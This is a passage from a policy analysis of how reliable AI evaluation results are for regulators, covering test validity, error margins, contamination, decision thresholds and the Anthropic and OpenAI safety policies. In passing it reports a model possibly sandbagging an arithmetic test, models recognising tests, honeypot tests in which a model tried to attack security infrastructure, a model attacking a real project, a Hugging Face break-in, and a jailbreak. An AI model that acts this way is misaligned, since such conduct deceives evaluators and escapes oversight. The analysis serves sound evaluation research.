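| April 2026 | UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network attack | Ministers and Ofcom told companies to improve their security | Informed the advice |
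| April 2026 | UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours | The US government did not order OpenAI to withdraw the model | No visible effect |
| June 2026 | Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the next day | Triggered the order, though officials seem to have had other motives |
| June 2026 | CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate, according to one official | Anthropic had to improve them before officials lifted the controls | Influenced the terms |
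| June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber rivalled Mythos on a hacking benchmark | Little | No visible effect |
| June 2026 | Officials considered GPT-5.6 "Mythos-like" | They asked OpenAI to release it to approved partners first | Led to a 13-day delay |

Paskov and colleagues described no case in which an evaluation result had changed an official decision. There are now at least two in which one probably did, the orders and requests concerning Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The increase is probably real, although their paper didn't set out to find such cases and may have missed some. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware also cited reports that Mythos had prompted the administration to consider a mandatory review of models before release, but the order that Trump signed in June made the review voluntary.

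These cases are weaker evidence of a lasting trend. The ones that changed an outcome all date from June 2026 and concern hacking, and they followed a large advance by a single family of models. Similar results also led to different decisions, as with GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6. If reliance had become routine, similar results would normally lead to similar decisions, or officials would explain the difference.

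The June cases fit the pattern that Hardy and colleagues found. Officials acted within days on a worrying result alone, but they ended the restrictions only after reassuring results came with meetings, promises and approval from several agencies. This may be reasonable when a mistake could be dangerous, but it makes a false alarm easier to cause than to correct.

The table also leaves out the most common official use of test results, China's registration of generative AI services. China makes far more decisions this way than any other country, but the practice was already well established in November 2024, so it adds little evidence that reliance has grown since then.

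In Washington, growth in policymakers' reliance on evaluation results may become harder to observe, because the White House has kept its voluntary testing framework private. The announcement did not say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. A classified score could now delay a model without anyone outside the government and the company knowing.

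The White House's September accord on self-policing leaves more decisions to companies. If the companies keep their promises, test results could have more influence on which models reach the public and less on what officials decide. Policymakers' reliance on the results would then appear to decline, but officials who choose not to regulate because they trust the companies' own tests are still relying on results they have not checked.

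## How accurate are the results that policymakers receive?

Evaluation results are fairly good at showing which models are ahead and how fast models are improving, but much worse at showing what a model can do in absolute terms, which an official needs to know before setting a threshold or stopping a release. Some scores overstate what a model can do outside the test, and others understate it because the testers didn't draw out the model's full abilities.

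### Four requirements

Tests have fallen short on all four of the requirements that Paskov and colleagues set: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability.

A test lacks internal validity when its result is partly a by-product of how the testers built or ran it. Paskov and colleagues cite an experiment with GPQA, a set of hard science questions, in which results varied noticeably over ten runs with the same wording. El Filali and Bedar describe agent tasks that leave out a file path the scoring program later expects, so the score partly measures whether the model guesses where to save its work.

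An evaluation result lacks external validity when it doesn't hold outside the test. El Filali and Bedar give the example of a multiple-choice medical question in which a patient complains of a sore elbow and the model picks option C. Real patients don't supply a list of options, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model gives good medical advice.

Outsiders can't reproduce METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said the debate needed "a far greater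 quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for the redactions, but legislators have to take the estimate on trust.

Results from different companies can be hard to compare because companies often run different versions of a test under one name. CVE-Bench, for example, contains 40 web applications with known flaws for models to exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI uses only 34 of them and gives its models no description of the flaws, so its scores are comparable only with those of testers who made the same choices. Shared software, such as UK AISI's Inspect, makes it easier for different testers to run a test the same way.

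Government testers have had similar trouble. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 as a pilot for their international network, and they found that small differences in method could affect the results. In a later joint exercise covering ten languages, the strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, as did the agreement between automated and human scoring.

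### What a test's name promises

Benchmarks are often named after a broad ability, such as reasoning or safety, but their tasks cover only a narrow part of it. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that many developers never clearly defined the ability they wanted to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, raises the same problem and adds that companies have commercial reasons to want high scores, whatever the scores measure.

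The cyber capability that worries governments consists of several abilities, since an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure exploit writing. It identified no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. A high score on cyber tests is therefore weak evidence that a model finds flaws that other models miss.

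A test also stops being useful when the best models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI considers CyberGym, a set of 1,507 past software flaws, to be "essentially saturated", partly because some of its descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber rivalled Mythos on this test in June 2026. Near the maximum, two models with similar scores can differ a lot in ability, so the comparison was weak evidence that they were equally dangerous. El Filali and Bedar cite a benchmark designer's rule of thumb that a benchmark is already useless if the best model scores 80% on it at release.

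METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) told policymakers in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that it had risen from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. Hours are easy to understand, but they can mislead because a task that takes people longer isn't always harder for an AI.

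In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time a task takes people. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

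### Missing margins of error

Developers often report a score without saying how much it could vary. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores three points higher is better or scored higher by chance.

METR publishes margins of error, and they are wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. METR called this measurement "extremely noisy". If a law had applied only to models with a horizon above 40 hours, regulators could not have told from this measurement whether it applied to Opus 4.6.

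One reason is that there are few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 in one important range of lengths, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. The human times used to set the scale are also uncertain. METR averages the times of people who finished a task and leaves out those who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, tried several corrections. The table compares some of its results with those of METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated existing models' horizons on a revised set of tasks.

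| Change in method | Effect on time horizons | Effect on doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's revised task set | Two versions of GPT-4 down 35% and 57%; GPT-5 up 55%; Claude Opus 4.5 up 11% | 89 days instead of 109, for models since 2024 |
| Counting failed human attempts | Up 28–47% | Less than 10% |
| A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | Less than 10% |

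The models themselves did not change between METR's two estimates. METR thinks the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Doubling times were steadier than the horizons, which is somewhat reassuring because British ministers passed a doubling time on to businesses. But the doubling times could still be wrong if more skilled people did the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without data that METR hasn't released.

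### Leaked questions and practice for the test

Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, which includes the questions and answers of many benchmarks. A model trained on a question may answer it from memory. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing more than a thousand new questions in the style of GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new questions, though the leading models' scores hardly changed.

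Testers can keep their questions secret, as CAISI does with some of its benchmarks, but companies can still practise on similar tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of METR's tasks in the range of lengths it examines are hacking competitions and machine-learning engineering, and that developers can buy similar tasks from data vendors. The essay doesn't accuse companies of trying to look good on METR's chart, since they have other reasons to want these skills. Their models do get better at hacking competitions, so the scores accurately reflect that skill, but they shouldn't be read as a measure of general ability. Bengio and colleagues similarly warned policymakers that gains from training for benchmarks don't always carry over smoothly to real applications.

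### Weak elicitation

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Researchers at Goodhart Labs had this problem with a mental arithmetic test. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動*, a Japanese news summary, reports that the tool for entering answers could also be used as a calculator. With this tool, Claude Fable 5.2 gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs. Without the shortcut, it gave up that early in 6 of 19 runs, worked longer and got more answers right.

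The model rarely used the calculator to cheat, so the shortcut should have made little difference. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, so the finding needs to be replicated. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced effort rather than deliberate sandbagging, but in either case the score would understate what the model can do.

Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. OpenAI reports whether a model succeeds at least once in 16 tries on its simulated networks, while Epoch AI's figures from UK AISI give average performance in a single attempt. If a model has a 10% chance in each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in 16 tries about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Both figures are correct, but the 81% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, and the 10% to an attacker whom defenders would catch after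 the first failure.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test. This mainly affects tests of a model's tendencies, because a good result may only show how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

In a UK AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and published its findings in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked only because it thought everything was simulated, although it may not have believed what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test, so the attack rate alone can't show whether they are better behaved or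 just better at recognizing tests.

Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, ran preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026 but declined to give a formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo thought the results would be poor evidence of either alignment or misalignment. Better experiments would have taken a long time to design. A missing assessment is less useful to officials than a pass or a fail, but a pass would have been misleading.

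### From the test to real work

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by over a hundred experts with support from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results often fail to predict how models perform in real use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy website, mentions inflated scores and unrealistic test conditions as possible causes.

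METR acknowledges several differences between its benchmark tasks and real work, which Witkin lists in *Against the METR graph*. A program must be able to score every task, which excludes much of the work that needs judgement. Models don't have to deal with other agents, they rarely need to economise on resources, and their mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, because the models' improvement on these tasks is real, but there is now good evidence that the gap between the tasks and real work is large.

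OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, on tasks with checkable answers, the best public model completes half of those that would take a person 27 hours. Such a model should complete far more than 46% of three-hour tasks.

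The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different kinds of tasks and OpenAI relied on estimates of how long people would need. OpenAI's success rates also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

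In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmark trends and real work is growing. But the same OpenAI figures show that the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in seven months, so officials who dismiss benchmark results because of the gap could be unprepared within a year.

The size of the gap probably also depends on the danger. Hacking resembles the checkable tasks that models are best at, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Making a virus takes practical laboratory skill, and in the trial with novices, models with high biology scores gave people no clear advantage. A benchmark score may therefore be better evidence about hacking than about biological weapons.

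### Why newer models are harder to measure

In METR's November update, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was only about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tests, which makes it harder to find tasks that the people can do and the models can't.

METR can add longer tasks, but people must first do them to measure how long they take. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists each do 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours in total and probably cost more than $1 million. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons would grow from 27 to 32 hours in less than a month.

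Testers can also set tasks that people have to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's experiments. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

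Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are rated "borderline above the bar" in evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Such ratings show that models are improving but not how fast, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Measurements are therefore more precise for work that models already do well than for the open-ended work where people disagree most about their abilities.

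### Checking a claim from outside

Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of getting a fairly reliable answer from imperfect tests. By June 2026, people disagreed about whether the model's hacking ability was a leap, as Anthropic said, or mostly hype, since GPT-5.5 matched it on several benchmarks. Part of the disagreement arose because different versions of the model shared the same name. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, but in April Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one. Scores on many of the benchmarks in these comparisons were also already close to the maximum.

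Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, including newer ones on which no model was close to the maximum score. It also allowed for tasks that no model could solve. ExploitGym's developers, for example, estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws in their benchmark allowed the required attack. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym and checked that its results held for any maximum of 50% or more.

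On this index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Epoch looked at real software to judge how well Mythos found flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear.

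The review still relied partly on scores that developers chose to publish, and Epoch couldn't confirm how one company ran its test. The review also came out almost two months after British ministers wrote to businesses about Mythos. Officials who need an answer within days will usually have only one or two results.

### Reporting standards

Epoch had to piece together how each company ran its tests. Several groups have proposed reporting standards that would put this information in the original report.

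STREAM, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers that followed it would fill many of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in the model reports of spring 2025.

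Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, ask testers to report six things:

- who they are
- what they tested
- how they tested it
- what access and resources they had
- how the developer or sponsor chose and paid them
- who reviewed the work

One study scored 20 AI evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. The reports did best on what was in the test (1.25) and how the testers ran it (1.15). They did badly on access and resources (0.35) and on how testers were chosen and paid (0.15). Two reports by government institutes, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, were among the better ones and scored 1.25 each. DeepSeek's report on R1 scored 0.22.

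When a report leaves out what access testers had, readers can't tell how accurate its results are, because testers who had a model only briefly, or only with its safeguards on, may have missed some of its abilities. The scores measure how fully a report describes the tests, not how good the tests were, so a report gets full marks for review if it states that nobody reviewed the work and explains why.

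Evaluation Cards, the reporting tool behind the 2026 interviews by Reuel, Chim and colleagues, collects published results for thousands of models. Only about 3% of these scores come with complete documentation of the test set-up. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* explains how officials can use the tool to check whether a score could be reproduced, which risks have no results, who ran the test, and whether two scores are comparable. In the guide's example, independent testers produced 69% of a leading model's results and its developer produced 31%. The guide recommends looking for independent confirmation when all the results in a category come from the developer.

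There isn't much evidence that developers are following these standards. The 3% figure suggests that few do, but it also includes academic benchmarks that no regulator would look at. The reports that Staufer and colleagues scored came out before the standards did, so their average score is only a baseline. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a stronger incentive to report in detail, but only to the AI Office, so independent reviewers like Epoch may never see the results.

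### The OECD roadmap and the proposed EU taskforce

Better reporting makes a weak test easier to spot, but someone still has to improve the tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* gives its authors' views, not the OECD's official position. It recommends that governments and companies:

1. combine common standards with tests for different languages, cultures and uses
2. test models throughout their lives, not only before release
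3. build up a supply of qualified examiners and ways to explain results to different audiences
4. adapt tests to each company's role, such as developing a model or building a product on it
5. involve industry, government, academia and civil society in developing the tests.

Testing after release would probably do most to close the evaluation gap, because it lets testers compare their predictions with what happened. The roadmap's main weakness is that it doesn't make anyone responsible for these steps or set deadlines. It does list work that governments could build on, including the testing bodies in 11 jurisdictions and a NIST project to write standards faster.

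Paskov and colleagues proposed an EU taskforce of independent experts, working within the AI Act's scientific panel or its advisory forum. It would publish standards for evaluations, update them about every 12 months, and describe experiments that could show whether a model poses a given risk. It would also approve third-party evaluators and audit tests run by developers, evaluators and the AI Office. Developers would commit to giving it access to versions of their models without safeguards and to reporting how many hours they spent on testing.

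Regular updates would answer the objection that detailed testing rules soon go out of date, since the taskforce could revise its standards without a new law. But Paskov and colleagues warned that the EU might not be able to match industry salaries, that the need for consensus could slow the taskforce down, and that extra procedures could discourage new evaluators when there are already too few. Even yearly updates may now be too slow. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year.

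There is no public sign that the Commission has set up the taskforce, but the EU has adopted parts of the proposal. The Code of Practice includes three of the four requirements, the scientific panel is tasked with helping develop evaluation methods, and the AI Office has a lead scientific adviser for model testing. But nobody has the specific job of publishing and regularly revising standards for running tests.

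## How does a weak evaluation lead to a wrong decision?

A test can clear a dangerous model (a false negative) or flag a safe one (a false positive). Whether either mistake leads to a wrong decision depends on how common dangerous models are, how much harm each mistake does, and whether officials know how often the test is wrong.

### A regulator with one test

Suppose a regulator must use a single test to decide whether to allow or restrict each new AI model. One model in ten is dangerous. The test passes 90% of safe models, and allowing a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as restricting a safe one. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

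If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected loss of 50p and restricting it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the regulator should restrict the model when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. Before any test the chance is 10%, so a regulator with no other information should restrict every model.

Now suppose the test catches 70% of dangerous models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 70 of them and passes 30. It also passes 810 of the 900 safe models. A model that passes therefore has a 30 in 840 chance of being dangerous, or 3.6%. That is much lower than the 10% chance before testing, but still above the 2% threshold for restricting a model. The regulator should restrict the model whether it passes or fails, so the result doesn't affect the decision.

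If the test catches 95% of dangerous models, only 5 of the 815 models that pass are dangerous (0.6%), and the regulator should release all 815. Releasing the models that pass is the better choice only if the test catches more than about 84% of dangerous models. In the last column of the table, restricting one safe model counts as a loss of 1.

| Dangerous models caught | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Better decision after a pass | Cost per 1,000 models of releasing all that pass |
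|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.6% | Restrict | 1,590 |
| 84% | About 2% | Either | About 900 |
| 95% | 0.6% | Release | 340 |

Restricting all 1,000 models would cost 900. A regulator that releases whatever passes the 70% test therefore does worse than one that restricts everything without testing. In this example, the weak test does harm only if the regulator mistakes it for a strong one. Regulators can easily make this mistake, because a pass looks the same whichever test produced it, and developers' reports often leave out what officials would need to tell a weak test from a strong one.

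A flag is also weaker evidence of danger than it looks, because most models are safe and each test wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones. The 70% test flags 160 models, of which 90 (56%) are safe, and the 95% test flags 185, of which 90 (49%) are safe. Restricting a flagged model is still right at these costs, even though the restriction will often turn out to have been unnecessary, as it may have been with Claude Fable 5.

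The right decision changes if the regulator weighs the two mistakes differently. If clearing a dangerous model is only 20 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the regulator can accept up to a 4.8% chance that the model is dangerous, and a pass on the 70% test is enough to clear it. Above a ratio of 27, a pass is no longer enough. Two officials who agree about the test could therefore disagree about whether to release the model, and more testing would not necessarily settle it.

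The share of dangerous models matters too. If it rises from 10% to 30%, with costs back at 50 to 1, a model that passes even the 95% test still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous. A test that was good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next, even if the test hasn't become worse.

### What a small sample can rule out

How many dangerous models a test catches depends partly on how many times testers run it. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability r on each attempt, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Testers who see no successes in n attempts can rule out, with 95% confidence, any r that would make that result less than 5% likely. After 20 failures, the highest rate they can't rule out is about 14%, and after 300 it is about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

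A model that never succeeds in 20 attempts could still have a success rate of about one in seven, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Ruling out a success rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

The number of attempts can decide which row of the table a test belongs in. Suppose dangerous models succeed in 5% of attempts, and the test flags any model that succeeds at least once. With 20 attempts, it catches 64% of dangerous models, which is too few to justify releasing models that pass. If the false alarm rate stays at 10%, the test reaches the break-even point at 36 attempts and catches 95% at 59. UK AISI's simulated network attack used ten attempts per model, far fewer than either.

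OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes "honeypot" tests of its GPT-6 Astra model, which gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The text of the announcement does not say how many tests OpenAI ran. Twenty tests would be enough to show a real improvement, since a model with Sol's rate would almost certainly try at least once. But 20 tests could not rule out that Astra would try one time in ten.

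### Why repeating a flawed test does not help

Repeated testing helps when each test misses different models. If a regulator requires models to pass two 70% tests whose mistakes are independent, only 9 of the 100 dangerous models pass both, along with 729 safe ones. The chance that a model that passes both is dangerous falls to 1.2%, which is low enough for release.

If both tests miss the same models, 30 dangerous ones still pass both. A model that passes both tests then has a 4.0% chance of being dangerous, slightly higher than after one test, because the second test wrongly flags some more of the safe models. A regulator who thought the tests were independent would wrongly release the models.

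Flaws of this kind are common in AI testing. In its log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had hidden much capability, but if it had, repeating the tests would have given the same low scores. Repeating a test also doesn't help when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because it will probably recognize the next test too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

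A second test is more useful if it has different weaknesses from the first. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks, which leaked answers could not explain.

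### Anthropic: "could not rule out"

Developers that tie safeguards to thresholds have had to decide what to do when a test doesn't settle whether a model has crossed one. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that under its policy the stricter safeguards applied if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below it.

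The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter safeguards. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards and applied them as a precaution. The safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic reserved the right to remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

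The worked example suggests why this was a sensible choice. Instead of withholding the model, Anthropic added protections that used some computing power and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. If such protections did a tenth as much harm as withholding a safe model, and fully removed the danger, they would be worthwhile whenever the chance of danger was above about 0.2%. The chance is still three times that after a model passes the 95% test.

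This caution had limits, because although an inconclusive test triggered the safeguards, Anthropic still decided what they had to protect against. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, which is critical of the release, reports that earlier the same month Anthropic had changed a footnote in its policy so that the security standard no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders. Previously, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

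### What Anthropic's 2026 revision conceded

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, saying that the science of evaluation was not developed enough to give "dispositive answers" (Anthropic, 2026). Models had approached thresholds, and the company often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them.

Anthropic's main example was biology. The models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

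Anthropic could act on this uncertainty itself, but the uncertainty made a "weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act. A company can add safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, but a legislature usually needs evidence that the danger exists before it will impose them on everybody.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it sets public safety goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic attributed the rewrite to ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could build alone. Weak evaluations therefore contributed to the change,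 but it's hard to say how much.

The thresholds have moved as well. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026, including one in May that revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Some revision is unavoidable when a policy describes dangers in advance, but revisions make it harder for outsiders to know what a model has passed.

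The threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, has caused the most confusion. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the equivalent threshold at the time, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. On 10 November, the company announced in a share-listing document that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on tests of existing models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic put that model below the threshold but called the assessment "uncertain".

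Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold of a doubled pace of progress. The blogger thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and reports that METR's estimate of a doubled pace had an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is near the middle of that interval, so the estimate could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. METR also compared progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy used 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not always notice faster progress promptly and might miss it in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

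### OpenAI: one inconclusive result and one underestimate

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reaches "High" capability. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets.

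On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it released the model with stronger safeguards.

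The precaution was therefore right, and it took less than four weeks to find out. Anthropic's biology tests stayed ambiguous for much longer. The difference probably has more to do with the subject than with the companies, because hacking results are much quicker to check than laboratory work.

OpenAI seems to have made the opposite mistake, underestimating a model, before one of its models broke into the Hugging Face platform in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring might have caught the break-in. It's unclear whether the underestimate came from a test score or a general judgement.

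OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. That is a lot of computing power at OpenAI's scale, which may be why the company had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Under the new rules, if the monitoring raises a top-priority alert and staff can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

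By November, OpenAI was also trying to rely less on any single judgement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. This reduces the harm a wrong test result can do, provided the layers don't all depend on the same estimate of what the model can do.

### When a score becomes a target

So far this section has treated a test's error rates as fixed, but using a test to make decisions can make it less accurate. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco build on the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they are being assessed start to aim for the measure rather than what it stands for. They compare AI testing with the emissions testing of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected a test and changed how the engine ran until it was over.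 They think AI is more prone to this problem because a model can adapt to a test without any engineer deciding that it should.

Their claim that nothing stands between the evaluation and the model's adaptation is too strong, because testers can keep their questions secret.

Esposito and Zhang put a related argument into a formula. A model's score s is its true quality q plus two kinds of error:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

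A benchmark score differs from a model's true quality by a systematic bias ξ, for example from leaked questions, and a random error ε/B. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions still distinguish the leading models. For a given true quality, the variance of the score is Var(ξ) + σ²/B², where σ² is the variance of ε. B falls as models master the easier questions and other questions leak, and halving B doubles the typical size of the random error. An official can then learn less from the same score than a year earlier, even though the score looks no different.

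Noise and weak elicitation can make a threshold much less reliable. Suppose a rule restricts models that score 60 or more on a test of dangerous abilities, and a dangerous model's true level is 70. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the test catches the model 98% of the time. If B halves, the standard deviation becomes 10 points and the test catches the model 84% of the time, which is the break-even rate in the earlier example. If the developer's weak elicitation also lowers the score by 5 points, the rate falls to 69%. Averaging many runs would reduce the noise but not the 5-point bias.

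Esposito and Zhang also show, in an economic model, that companies have more reason to influence a benchmark's design as the consequences of its scores grow. This result follows from the model's assumptions and isn't evidence that a company has done so, but it suggests that writing a test into law could make the test worse.

### Do safety tests degrade too?

There is good evidence that capability benchmarks lose value in this way. Gasser and colleagues cite the contamination of tests used for GPT-4 and Llama 2, and Esposito and Zhang cite similar cases. Esposito and Zhang's own data show what companies pay experts to write and judge difficult tasks, and support their claim that good questions are expensive. Their q could stand for safety as well as capability, but they don't test whether the argument holds for safety.

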